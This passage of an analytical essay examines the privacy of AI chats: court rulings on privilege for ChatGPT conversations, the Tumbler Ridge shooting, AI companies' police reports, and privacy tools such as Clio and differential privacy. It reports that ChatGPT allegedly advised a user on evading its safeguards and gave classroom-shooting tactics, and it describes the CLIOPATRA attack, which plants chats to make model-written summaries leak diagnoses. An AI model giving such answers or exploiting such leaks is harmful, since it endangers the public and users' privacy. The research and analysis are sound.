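On the day Rakoff announced his ruling, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti reached a different result in Michigan. Sohyon Warner had sued her former employer, Gilbarco, for discrimination and retaliation. According to *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom*, her relationship with her lawyer had broken down, so she represented herself. Gilbarco demanded everything about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit. She objected that she had used ChatGPT as a drafting tool.

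Patti decided the dispute under the work-product doctrine, which protects material that people prepare for litigation. He called AI programs "tools, not persons", in a passage quoted in Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes*, and warned that treating every upload as a waiver would destroy the doctrine in almost any modern office. According to Hinshaw's *Attorneys Weigh In on Work Product, Attorney-Client Privilege in the AI Age*, Patti thought people lose this protection only if they disclose the material to an opponent or in a way that makes an opponent likely to get it. It therefore made no difference that OpenAI's staff might see what Warner typed.

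Rakoff had also held that Heppner's documents did not qualify as work product, because Heppner made them on his own initiative and they did not reflect his lawyers' strategy.

Several judges have since agreed with Patti. Bean Kinney's *AI Discovery After Heppner* reports that in March a federal court in Colorado protected another self-represented litigant's AI documents, because the litigant was both party and advocate. In June a Texas judge, Grant Dorfman, extended the protection to Kris Tate, a businessman whose company had lawyers. The Texas rule covers material prepared "by or for a party", and Tate was preparing his company's case. According to National Law Review's *Everything's Bigger in Texas, Including Work Product Protection for AI Chats*, Dorfman read the chats privately, ordered Tate's company to hand over a few pages that did not qualify, and made it disclose which of the other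 side's documents it had shared with ChatGPT.

The next day a New York judge, Rhonda Fischer, blocked litigants from obtaining their opponent's entire ChatGPT account, which they had demanded directly from OpenAI. The opponent, who had no lawyer, had compared his use of ChatGPT to writing on a legal pad or discussing strategy with a colleague. Mondaq's *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* quotes Fischer as finding it "entirely reasonable" for people to expect some privacy when using these tools.

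Much of the apparent disagreement between these rulings comes from treating privilege and the protection for a litigant's notes as one doctrine. Telling a secret to the wrong person can end its privilege, but a litigant's notes lose their protection only if an opponent is likely to get them, and OpenAI was not Warner's opponent. The rulings do still conflict in part, since Dorfman expressly refused to follow Rakoff.

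Commentators disagree about whether a chatbot is a tool or someone to talk to. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call the Heppner decision flawed and say it threatens the legal help people can get from AI. They ask whether a defendant who used an AI translator would lose his privilege. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the decision on the ground that generative AI acts as a party to the conversation.

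Both descriptions partly fit. Claude can suggest a better defence, which a legal pad can't, but the company that runs it keeps a transcript, which doesn't usually happen when someone talks to a colleague. It seems more useful to ask who can read the words and what those people have promised to do with them. By that test, a program running entirely on Heppner's own computer would be much closer to the legal pad than Claude was, even if it gave the same answers.

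The rulings also leave a large gap. They give some protection, at least before these judges, to a sacked worker who is preparing her own lawsuit. They probably don't protect a worker who asks ChatGPT whether to report her boss, months before she thinks of suing, or Ruth, who isn't preparing for litigation.

### The shooting in Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI staff flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI closed the account that month for breaking its rules on violent content but didn't tell the police. The company has acknowledged all of this.

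How OpenAI decided not to contact the police is less certain. The AZB cites a Wall Street Journal report in which whistleblowers claimed that senior leaders had overruled recommendations to do so. Cia Edmonds, whose 12-year-old daughter survived gunshot wounds to the head and neck, has said as a party to a lawsuit that 12 employees wanted to contact the police. According to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI said the chats did not show the imminent and credible risk that it required before going to the police.

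Van Rootselaar later evaded the ban with a second account. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five pupils and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. The AZB gives the number killed as nine rather than eight, presumably because it includes her.

Edmonds sued OpenAI in Vancouver in March. In April she dropped that case to join other families suing in California. Their lawyers explained that Canadian law caps damages for pain and suffering at about C$470,000 (CityNews, *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims' families suing ChatGPT parent company in California*, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised in April for the failure to notify the police.

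Witnesses to the shooting announced 30 more lawsuits at the start of September. In Winnipeg Free Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026), British Columbia's premier said the suits followed because OpenAI walked away from mediation. The province filed its own suit on 21 September, though the AZB dates that suit to February, the month of the shooting. By late November, OpenAI faced 38 suits in an American federal court, according to CIVICUS LENS's *AI Governance* (2026).

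British Columbia alleges, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*, that one telephone call to the police "could have prevented the tragedy". The police would have had to find Van Rootselaar, believe the warning and have legal grounds to act, and a warning to the campus police did not save Tatiana Tarasoff. The suit also accuses OpenAI of selling a defective product and of aiding and abetting the shooting, so it concerns ChatGPT's answers as well as the company's silence. Mother Jones published chats in which, it says, ChatGPT described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom and advised Van Rootselaar on avoiding its safeguards. CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026) reports that ChatGPT also called a 3D-printed ammunition device "super cute". If these chats are genuine, comparing OpenAI to a therapist who kept a patient's secret leaves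 out the most serious part of the complaint, which concerns ChatGPT's own answers.

OpenAI's threshold also looks wrong for a company in its position, because someone with no other way to reduce a serious danger has less reason to wait until it is imminent. The shooting came nearly eight months after the ban, so the danger may well not have been imminent in June. A therapist who reaches that conclusion can see the patient again the next week. OpenAI instead closed the account, which did nothing to treat or restrain Van Rootselaar and ended the conversation that might have shown the company that the danger was growing. When she opened another account, the company evidently did not act on the link between the two in time.

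That argument holds only if the June chats revealed a credible plan. Outsiders couldn't judge whether they did while OpenAI kept the chats secret. The province had asked to see them before it sued, and OpenAI had refused. After the lawsuits quoted from the chats, the company asked the court to seal them, citing the police investigation, a federal law on stored communications and British Columbia's privacy law.

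Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected these arguments on 3 December. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that neither the Canadian police nor the province had asked her to seal anything, and the province opposed sealing. In more than a month, nobody in British Columbia had claimed that publication would invade their privacy. Corley allowed redactions of practical advice on making explosives and other weapons. She refused to redact possible sexual content involving a minor, because a central issue in the case was how ChatGPT answered someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems.

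Confidentiality normally protects a user such as Ruth from OpenAI's carelessness or curiosity. In this case the user was dead, and the company was asking to keep secret a record that could show whether its product had helped her. If the law gives chats special protection, the user should be the one who can claim it, much as therapy privilege belongs to the patient. A company should not be able to use a customer's privacy to keep its product's answers out of court.

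### Reports from Anthropic

Anthropic reported threats to the authorities at least three times between August and December 2026. On 14 August a user in San Francisco threatened its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in a chat with Claude and said he had bought an AR-15 rifle. Anthropic told the police, who did not arrest or charge the user. In September a Florida woman told Claude she would "shoot up" her county sheriff's office, and a message the next day allegedly mentioned a new gun. Software flagged the chat, a human reviewer judged the threat credible, and Anthropic reported it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office* reports that court records show a felony charge against her.

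She said she had been using Claude as a diary. The Florida law applies to a threat sent "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person", so her prosecution may depend on Anthropic's staff being able to read what she wrote. If she had written the same sentence in a notebook and put it in a drawer, it would be hard to call it a threat.

On 24 November a man in Namyangju, South Korea, told Claude that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters. Anthropic sent his messages and personal information to the FBI, which contacted the Korean police. The police traced him through his IP address and searched his flat on 2 December, with a tactical unit on standby, but found no explosives. He told them that Claude's answers had made him angry and that he had been joking. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Shares Claude User's Messages and Data With FBI* (2026) reports that police had not booked him but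 were considering charges.

In a fourth case, police in San Antonio arrested a 22-year-old man over queries in an Anthropic chat on 11 August about shooting at a nearby primary school. The FBI had alerted the police, but Tom's Hardware doesn't report who alerted the FBI.

Two of the three known reports from Anthropic concerned threats against Anthropic. This may mean very little, since a threat against a famous company makes the news and most reports to the police don't. But a company has a stronger interest in reporting threats against its own staff than in reporting customers who might harm strangers. If it applies its reporting threshold entirely at its own discretion, outsiders can't check whether it treats the two alike.

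Anthropic's privacy policy, effective from 10 September, allows the company to disclose information if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or to property. Its report on government requests in late 2025 used a narrower phrase, "danger of death or serious physical injury", but didn't count information the company had volunteered. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, complains that Anthropic has published no threshold for these referrals. The policy's general standard makes clear that disclosure is possible, but not how likely or how serious the harm has to be. The policy is also broader than the duties that therapists and lawyers have in most places because it covers property, and few people would want their psychologist to call the police about a threat to a car.

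OpenAI also reports people to law enforcement. It told the FBI about a Florida man who had written to ChatGPT in March about killing his former girlfriend. He pleaded guilty in August and received eight years' probation. OpenAI claimed in a post on 30 October that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September (summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026). It gave no breakdown, so readers can't tell how many of the people it referred were dangerous.

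### Is an AI company like a therapist?

The families' claim resembles the one that Tarasoff's parents brought against her killer's therapists. But in TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*, Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, points out that therapists are licensed, are trained to assess threats and must meet strict legal standards, while AI companies lack that expertise and accountability.

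The gap in expertise may be smaller than it seems, because therapists are bad at predicting violence. A chatbot company may also have a much longer record than a therapist gets in an hour a week. Still, a psychiatrist who hears Ruth say she could kill Tom can see her face, ask what she means, and compare it with how she usually talks, while a reviewer has only the text. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, says in the same article that current technology can't reliably tell a novelist plotting a murder from someone planning one. He thinks a credible threat shows up only as a pattern over several sessions. That is plausible, but it means a company would need to keep and examine more of each user's history to wrongly accuse fewer of them.

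Licensing matters because it gives professionals a reason both to report threats and to keep confidences. A psychologist can lose her licence for ignoring an obvious threat or for gossiping about her patients. An OpenAI reviewer has no licence to lose. A company could hire licensed clinicians to make the final decision, which would help with training, but they would still answer to an employer with its own reasons to report or stay silent.

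According to Bryan Choi, a law professor at the University of Colorado, current law doesn't recognise a "special relationship" between a chatbot and its user that would make a company liable for failing to alert the police. Courts could extend the idea to chatbots, as California's extended it from contagious diseases to violent patients. But a therapist's duty to warn is an exception to a strong duty of silence, and patients accept it as part of a relationship that otherwise protects them. If courts applied only the duty to warn to chatbots, users would be subject to the exception without the confidentiality that therapy patients have.

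A company can also change what its product does before it considers a police report, which the analogy makes seem like the main choice. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI plans to make ChatGPT answer more cautiously when recent chats contain warning signs, and to restrict detailed accounts of past mass attacks. In the Missouri case, ChatGPT urged the student to call the emergency services as his messages became more aggressive. None of these measures requires anyone to break a confidence, and refusing to explain how to modify a gun would be right even if the user wanted the information for a novel.

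### A filter with a million false alarms

A therapist may have fifty patients and know all of them, while an AI company may have hundreds of millions of users, most of whom its staff will never notice. This difference affects the accuracy of a warning, as an invented example shows.

Suppose that a chatbot has a billion users and that 1,000 of them are planning violence. A filter that catches 90 per cent of the planners and wrongly flags just 0.1 per cent of everyone else would flag 900 planners and about a million other people. Only about one flagged user in 1,100 would be planning violence, so the police would learn almost nothing if the company sent them every name.

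Human review can greatly reduce the share of reports that are mistaken. Suppose reviewers given lenient instructions report 90 per cent of the flagged planners and 1 per cent of the people flagged by mistake, while reviewers given strict instructions report 50 per cent and 0.1 per cent.

| | Planning violence | Not planning violence | Proportion planning violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
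| Flagged by the filter | 900 | about 1,000,000 | about 1 in 1,100 |
| Reported after lenient review | 810 | about 10,000 | about 1 in 13 |
| Reported after strict review | 450 | about 1,000 | about 1 in 3 |

Lenient review finds 360 more planners than strict review, but it also sends the police to about 9,000 more people who weren't planning anything, or 25 for each extra planner. Some of those visits would resemble the search in Namyangju, and some would frighten a person who was already unwell. As with therapists, a public rule should settle whether stopping one attacker justifies 25 such visits.

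If each review took ten minutes, about a hundred full-time staff could get through a million of them in a year, so cost isn't the main obstacle. The harder problem is that about a million people who had planned nothing would have a stranger read what they had written. Ruth would probably be among them if she had told ChatGPT that she could kill Tom. Analysing conversations in aggregate may tell a company a good deal without this intrusion, but it can't identify the one person who needs to be stopped.

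The example's assumptions favour the company. It assumes that people who plan violence mention it to a chatbot, and that reviewers correct the filter's mistakes even though they see the same words the filter did. It also assumes that mistakes affect all groups equally, but Sharma warns that monitoring tools could flag minority groups disproportionately. If the filter wrongly flagged 0.5 per cent of a group that made up a tenth of users, and about 0.06 per cent of everyone else, that group would account for half of the million false alarms.

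Given these numbers, a company can't report every flagged user, but that does little to excuse OpenAI's decision about Van Rootselaar. The filter had flagged her account, and human reviewers had read the chats and reportedly argued about them. Her account is bound to stand out in hindsight, and outsiders can't yet tell how many others looked just as alarming that June but belonged to people who hurt nobody.

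### Privilege, reporting duties and published thresholds

The best argument for an AI privilege is that people who can't afford a lawyer or a therapist increasingly ask a chatbot instead. If Ruth can speak freely because she pays a psychiatrist, it seems unfair that a poorer woman creates evidence against herself by asking a chatbot the same questions. The AZB mentions an Australian study which found that children may be more comfortable disclosing sexual abuse to a chatbot than to a responsible adult. Stevens's argument about "unspoken evidence" would then apply to chatbots, because people will stop writing these chats if courts can easily use them.

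Scalia's reply applies even more strongly here. Rakoff cites an estimate that more than 800 million people use one AI platform each week, and they do so without a privilege. Perhaps many of them wrongly believe that nobody else can read what they type. If so, publicity about cases like Heppner's could make them more guarded, as news about surveillance seems to have done to Wikipedia's readers. Nobody seems to have measured this yet.

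A privilege for every chat would go too far, because chatbots also write advertisements, invoices and software. A narrower one could cover people seeking legal, medical or psychological help, with the usual exceptions for planning a crime and for serious danger to others. It would be awkward to apply, since one chat can cover both a recipe and a divorce. Dorfman showed that a judge can read a set of chats and separate the protected pages. But a user, like Stevens's therapy patient, has to decide what to say before a judge sees it. A company could reduce this uncertainty by offering a separate mode for legal, medical and psychological conversations, with a clear label and terms that forbid training on them.

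A privilege wouldn't stop the company from calling the police. Preventing that would require a duty of confidentiality, and the dispute is about its exceptions. Some people want the law to require companies to report chats that reveal a serious threat. Caio Machado, an AI policy researcher interviewed by CIVICUS LENS, observes that without legal requirements, safeguards depend largely on each company's own policies. A legal duty to report would apply to every company, including those worried that reporting users to the police would drive customers away.

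Jenin Younes, a civil rights lawyer, argues in TechCentral.ie that compulsory monitoring of private chats could violate constitutional rights. Legislators could avoid part of this problem by requiring companies to report what they find without requiring them to search, as American law already does with images of child sexual abuse. Companies could then escape the duty by not looking, just as a therapist under Justice Mosk's rule could escape it by not forming an opinion. If legislators instead punished companies for every threat they *should* have noticed but missed, companies would protect themselves by reporting thousands of harmless people. People planning violence could switch to a model running on their own computer, where no company sees the chat.

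It seems defensible to give AI companies a limited duty to tell the police when a trained reviewer has concluded that a user probably intends to kill or seriously injure someone, whether or not the attack is imminent. Niki Sharma, who was British Columbia's attorney general when the province sued, instead asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code to hold AI companies responsible for crimes arising from their technology. That might punish a company whose chatbot helped a killer, but it would give reviewers little guidance about when to call the police.

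Companies could publish thresholds sooner, since they don't have to wait for Parliament or Congress. Doing so would satisfy Thompson's demand for openness about the rules of secrecy. The experiment with Californian pupils also suggests that a promise of confidentiality with stated exceptions makes people more willing to talk than no promise. A company can publish the standard its reviewers apply while keeping the filter's trigger words secret, which meets most of the objection that dangerous users would learn how to stay below the threshold. Someone who knows that OpenAI reports credible plans to kill can't do much with that information except hide the plan from ChatGPT, which also prevents him from asking for its help.

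A useful policy would specify whether threats to property count, who makes the final decision, and how much of the conversation goes to the police. In the Korean case, IBTimes UK could not establish whether Anthropic had sent Claude's replies as well as the man's threats, though he said the replies had provoked him. The company should also publish how many accounts its software flagged, how many its staff read, how many they reported, and what the police found. Companies will choose flattering categories if nobody checks, so an independent body should be able to inspect a sample of the decisions, including decisions not to report.

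## Can AI oversight find harm without exposing everything?

Randomised response, a survey method that S. L. Warner proposed in 1965, lets researchers learn how common a secret is without learning who has it. Suppose a researcher uses one version of it to ask 1,000 office workers whether they have hidden an illness from their employer. Each worker privately flips a coin. If it lands heads, she answers truthfully. If it lands tails, she flips again and says yes for heads and no for tails.

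If 35 per cent of the workers say yes, the researcher can estimate p, the true share with a hidden illness. Half of the workers answered truthfully, and another quarter said yes because of the coin, so 0.5p + 0.25 = 0.35, and p is 20 per cent.

Ruth, the office manager who takes lithium, can say yes without revealing her illness, because the coin toss may have determined her answer. Her answer still gives her employer some information. A worker with a hidden illness says yes 75 per cent of the time, and a worker without one says yes 25 per cent of the time, so a yes raises the probability that Ruth is hiding an illness from 20 per cent to about 43 per cent. That is far from proof, but an employer willing to act on a guess, like those in Agan and Starr's experiment, could still hold it against her.

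This protection makes the researcher's estimate less precise. She needs nearly six times as many workers to match the precision she would get from honest answers to a direct question, though people with something to hide often don't answer direct questions honestly.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy turns the idea behind the coin into a general rule, which limits how much any one person's data can change the results that other people see. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the usual definition. Let M be a procedure with some randomness in it, such as the survey. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ in one record, and any set of possible results E,

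Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) means more privacy. The other number, δ (delta), is a small allowance for cases where the limit fails, and in the survey it is zero. Ruth says yes with probability 0.75 if she is hiding an illness and 0.25 if she isn't. A yes is therefore three times as likely if she is hiding an illness, and a no is three times as likely if she isn't. So e^ε = 3, and ε is ln 3, or about 1.1.

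So her answer can at most triple the odds of anything her employer suspects about her. The odds that she was hiding an illness were 1 to 4 before the survey and are 3 to 4 after a yes, which is the 43 per cent above. This limit holds however much the employer already knows. Removing names from a dataset doesn't guarantee such a limit, since someone who knows Ruth's age, job and working hours may still be able to pick out her record.

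The protection weakens with repeated use. If the researcher asks the same question ten times, with fresh coins each time, ε rises to 10 × ln 3 and the odds could grow by a factor of 3^10, or 59,049. The employer would only need to count how often Ruth said yes. This is a problem for chatbots, because some people use them every day.

Companies usually collect the true data and add random noise to the totals before anyone sees them, rather than asking users to flip coins. Users therefore have to trust whoever adds the noise. With ε set to 1, a standard method usually shifts a count by no more than one. That hardly affects a count of 5,000, but someone who sees a count of 1 can't rule out a true figure of 0.

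### Structured transparency

An overseer checking on an AI company has to worry about who handles the raw chats and whether the reported totals are true, as well as what people can infer from those totals. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) offers a framework for such problems. Structured transparency means designing an information flow so that it answers a permitted question and reveals little else. For example, the handler of a bomb-sniffing dog learns whether a suitcase contains explosives without learning what else is in it. The paper refers to Nissenbaum's contextual integrity for the question of which flows are good, and concentrates on how to enforce a flow that people have already chosen, a task it divides into five parts.

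Input privacy lets people process information that they can't see. A hospital could let researchers calculate the average weight of newborn babies without showing them any baby's record. One way to do this is secure multi-party computation, in which several computers each get a fragment of the data that is meaningless alone and work out the answer together. Another is to process the data in a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read.

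Output privacy stops people from working out the underlying data from the answer to a query. For example, if a hospital publishes the average birth weight for a week when only one baby was born, it reveals that baby's weight. Differential privacy is designed to prevent this.

Input verification shows that data came from a trustworthy source. A driving licence proves to a barman that a customer is old enough to drink, but it also shows him her address. She could instead use a digital signature and a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement without revealing anything else, to show that the licensing office had certified her age.

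Output verification shows that someone did a calculation as agreed. For example, an auditor might want to know whether a bank's credit-scoring program treats groups fairly, but the bank won't publish the program. Trask and colleagues think cryptographic proofs, combined with the tools for input privacy, could let the auditor run a few tests and be sure they ran correctly without seeing the program.

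Flow governance determines who can change the arrangement. Some safe-deposit boxes open only with two keys held by different people. Secure multi-party computation can similarly split control over data among several parties so that none can act alone.

An inspector who may read everything might misuse it, and so might anyone appointed to watch the inspector. Trask and colleagues call this old difficulty the recursive oversight problem, and they hope these tools will increasingly let auditors check data they can't read. They also concede that the tools serve bad purposes equally well. A company could analyse its users' data under perfect encryption and then use what it learned to manipulate them.

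### How Clio works

Anthropic built a system called Clio to learn how people were using Claude without having its staff read their conversations (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). Suppose Ruth had asked Claude about her lithium.

1. A model reads her conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what she wanted, with an instruction to leave out private information. The answer might be "asks about the effects of stopping a mood stabiliser".
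2. A program converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and puts answers with similar numbers into the same group. Ruth's probably ends up with other questions about psychiatric drugs.
3. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model looks at a sample from each remaining group and writes a title and a short summary, again without private information.
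5. Another check by a model removes any group whose summary still contains something private. This includes facts about very small groups, such as a business with 15 employees.
6. Clio arranges the groups into a hierarchy, from broad subjects to narrow ones, for analysts to browse.

To test whether Clio sorted conversations correctly, Tamkin and colleagues had a model write 19,476 chats on known subjects. Clio put 94 per cent of them in the right category, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. Chats written to fit a list of categories are presumably easier to sort than real ones, which change subject. In a separate audit of 5,000 real conversations, the researchers found no private information in the final groups. Clio cost only about $49 to run on 100,000 conversations.

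Anthropic also used Clio to look for abuse. Clio found a large group of accounts that were all asking for search-engine keywords on the same subject. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were together running a spam operation, so Anthropic banned them. Anthropic also used Clio to check its safety filters. The filters had been flagging people who wanted help with their CVs and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how much damage a monster could do, while often missing translations of sexually explicit text.

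In this safety work, Anthropic leaves out the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to particular accounts. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* tells users that Clio gives employees no access to raw conversations and never analyses a specific individual's behaviour. That describes Anthropic's research with Clio, not this safety work.

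### Can Clio leak?

Most of Clio's safeguards are instructions to language models, and nobody can prove that a model will follow an instruction every time. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) built a copy of the system and attacked it. They invented 100 patients, each with a chatbot conversation about an illness, and added each conversation to about 1,000 real ones from a public collection. The attacker knew the patient's age, sex and one symptom, and could plant chats written to make the system reveal the patient's information. The attacker then tried to read the diagnosis from the published summaries.

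When Clio ran on Claude models, the attacker named the right disease for 39 per cent of the patients, though a capable model could guess it for 22 per cent from age, sex and symptom alone. In a variant where the attacker answered only when a summary had revealed a disease, he named one for 17 per cent of patients and was right every time. With a different family of models, which Clio's instructions were not designed for, the figure was 65 per cent. With Claude models, it fell to 2 per cent when the data contained 100,000 chats, even though the attacker now knew five symptoms. Annamalai and colleagues left out Clio's final privacy check in these runs, but they tested such checks separately and found that the checks missed major leaks.

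Anthropic has since renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights" and begun to let outsiders query it. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a trial with research groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group studied about 250,000 conversations but saw only summaries and numbers. The Stanford group found that in more than half of the conversations it studied, people handed Claude work with serious consequences. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. When a summary showed people breaking Anthropic's rules, the company sent the aggregated data to its Safeguards team.

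Before publishing the results, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify somebody. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), they identified no one but linked one group to a popular open-source project.

Annamalai and colleagues don't think this audit rules out their attack, because the specialists worked only from the published summaries and planted no chats. Anthropic had considered planted chats and judged them impractical, because an attacker wouldn't know which weeks a study would cover or what it would ask, and few of the planted chats would survive the random sampling. Annamalai and colleagues answer that an outside researcher, or a friend of one, might know what the study would ask. They add that Clio's privacy now depends mainly on how hard it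 is to insert a very large number of chats, perhaps millions.

Anthropic seems right that an ordinary user is in little danger, because the experiment always included the patient's chat in the data, whereas a real study would probably never sample it. But 2 patients in 100 is a lot for a system that is supposed to protect everyone, and those patients have no way of knowing that they are the ones affected.

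Hiding the conversations also hides mistakes, because a researcher using Insights can't read the chats to check whether Claude described them properly. Anthropic warns that if Claude is asked to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one each time, however trivial. The instructions for writing summaries also slightly favour groups that clearly describe harm. A regulator who didn't know this might conclude that Claude's users were much more dangerous than they are.

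### Summaries with a guarantee

Liu and colleagues at Google built Urania to produce summaries like Clio's with a mathematical guarantee of privacy. It adds noise when it groups the chats, counts the chats in each group, and picks each group's most common keywords. A model then writes the summary from the keywords without seeing the chats, so it can't repeat anything else from them, even if somebody has planted instructions telling it to.

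The guarantee makes Urania's summaries less complete. Liu and colleagues checked how many of the subjects found by a simplified Clio also appeared in them. Without any noise, Urania covered 91 per cent of those subjects. It covered 72 per cent in the least private setting they tested and only 8 per cent in the most private, as the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to about 300.

Even the most private setting allows much more leakage than the coin-flipping survey. Leaving aside the choice of keywords to look for, its ε adds up to 4, so one conversation could raise the odds that a suspicion is true by a factor of up to 55. In the least private setting, ε is 16 and the factor is nearly nine million. These are worst-case limits, and the real leakage is probably far smaller, but a limit of nine million is too high to offer much reassurance.

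Urania also protects only one conversation at a time. If Ruth asks about lithium every night for a month, the thirty conversations together can expose her. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) notes that one person's conversations can affect both the grouping and several of the totals, so a guarantee that covers all of a person's conversations requires a cap on how much each user contributes.

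Google uses a system with that stronger guarantee for a simpler task. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how the system analyses transcripts from Recorder, an app on Google's Pixel phones, for users who have agreed to help improve the app. The phone encrypts each transcript and specifies which programs may decrypt it. A model inside a secure enclave then assigns the transcript to a topic, such as a business meeting or a note to self. The enclave counts the transcripts in each topic and adds enough noise to keep ε at 1 for each user. Google's staff see only these noisy totals. Google has published the code so that outsiders can check that the enclave does nothing else, although Lagzdin and Ramage acknowledge that current enclaves have known weaknesses. Sorting recordings into topics chosen in advance requires far less detail than finding unexpected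 uses, which Clio was built to do.

### When the company can't read the chat

An enclave can also protect a conversation while a chatbot is answering it. In private inference, the provider runs the model but can't read what the user typed or what the model replied. Ruth's phone would check that the server was running the published program in a genuine enclave, then encrypt her message so that only the enclave could open it. The model would answer inside the enclave, return an encrypted reply and keep no copy. Apple has run some of its AI features on such a system, called Private Cloud Compute, since 2024. Homomorphic encryption would avoid the need to trust the hardware, because it lets a computer calculate with data without decrypting it. But Trask and colleagues note that it takes heavy computation even for fairly simple tasks.

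A company that has no copy of Ruth's chat can't leak it, train on it or hand it to her opponent in a lawsuit. It also gives up most of the ways in which companies now look for dangerous users:

- No reviewer can read a flagged chat to judge whether the threat is real.
- Nobody can look back over several weeks of chats for the kind of pattern that Barez thinks distinguishes a credible threat.
- Staff can't compare accounts, so an operation like the one that produced search-engine spam is much harder to notice.
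- The company can't easily learn that its filter objects to Dungeons & Dragons.
- After an attack, investigators may have no record of what the chatbot told the attacker, unless he kept one himself. The families from Tumbler Ridge would have had much less to put before a judge, which would have suited OpenAI.

Some protection against harm survives, because the model can still refuse to help and a filter inside the enclave can end the conversation. The developer could also program the enclave to release a chat to human reviewers when the filter detected a threat to someone's life. Anyone who read the published code would know that this could happen, which is more than most users know now. But the privacy of the chats would then depend on the filter's accuracy, and even a good filter raises a great many false alarms.

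### Why totals can't stop one attacker

An alarm that analysed everybody's chats with differential privacy would be nearly useless to police trying to detect one user planning an attack, and it wouldn't identify him. If ε is 1 and δ is zero, adding one person's data can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely. So if the alarm rings 90 per cent of the time when the planner's chats are included, it must ring at least 33 per cent of the time when they aren't.

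Better engineering can't make a differentially private system identify a single attacker. Differential privacy means that the results look much the same with or without any one person, but to stop an attack the police need a result that differs because of one person. Lagzdin and Ramage consider it a strength of their system that even a question designed to single out one user would fail. Clio's research version has no formal privacy guarantee, but it has a similar limit because it drops small groups. Tamkin and colleagues accept that it isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

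Totals can still make an individual attack less likely by helping a company correct its product. If they showed that a chatbot often gave tactical advice to people who said they were writing a thriller, the company could change those answers for every user, including an attacker it will never identify. Totals can also improve the filters, so that strangers read the chats of fewer harmless people.

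### Who should hold the key?

Stopping a particular attacker eventually requires identifying him. Staged access is meant to limit how many other people are exposed in the process by requiring stronger evidence before anyone sees more detail. Anthropic's safety work with Clio partly follows this pattern. Staff notice a suspicious group, a few designated reviewers read the flagged conversations, and the company removes accounts only after that review.

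A stricter version for threats of violence might look like this.

| Evidence so far | What becomes visible | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| None | Totals with noise added | The company |
| A filter flags a chat | A summary without a name | A trained reviewer |
| The summary suggests a plan to kill | The relevant messages, still without a name | A second reviewer |
| The messages make a serious attack probable | The user's identity, for the police | The company and an outside official |

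In the earlier example of a chatbot with a billion users, the filter flagged 900 people who were planning violence and about a million who weren't. Suppose that reviewers who see only summaries pass on 90 per cent of the planners and 5 per cent of the others. Someone would then read the messages of about 51,000 people instead of a million, but the reviewers would miss 90 planners, or one for roughly every 10,500 people whose messages go unread. The summaries would also need different instructions from Clio's, which tell the model to leave out identifying details. Those details could include the name of a school, which may be the best evidence that a threat is real.

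The scheme's value depends heavily on who controls the last row. In November 2026 Anthropic launched Smart Reports, which lets an employer that pays for Claude see how a team uses it. According to Clubic's *Cet outil d'Anthropic permettra à votre patron de surveiller votre travail*, the reports replace names with "User" by default. The employer can let readers reveal the names, and the system logs each time someone does. Chats about health, politics, religion, union activity, private life or complaints of harassment count only towards overall statistics, and the employer can't change this. If Ruth asked about lithium on her work account, her boss would get no summary of it.

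Those fixed limits are good, and they may matter a great deal for harassment complaints. But the rest of the system depends on permission rather than evidence, so an employer can reveal the names without suspecting anybody. A log won't restrain him unless somebody else reads it. Anthropic says it didn't design the reports for judging individual performance, but that is unlikely to stop a manager who wants to use them that way.

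An AI company that held the only key to its users' identities could act fast, but its own interests might affect which chats it opened. The police would be poor candidates because, once they could open chats alone, they would have a strong incentive to do so for lesser crimes. A judge is more independent and already decides when officers may search a house, but takes time and hears only what the applicant chooses to present.

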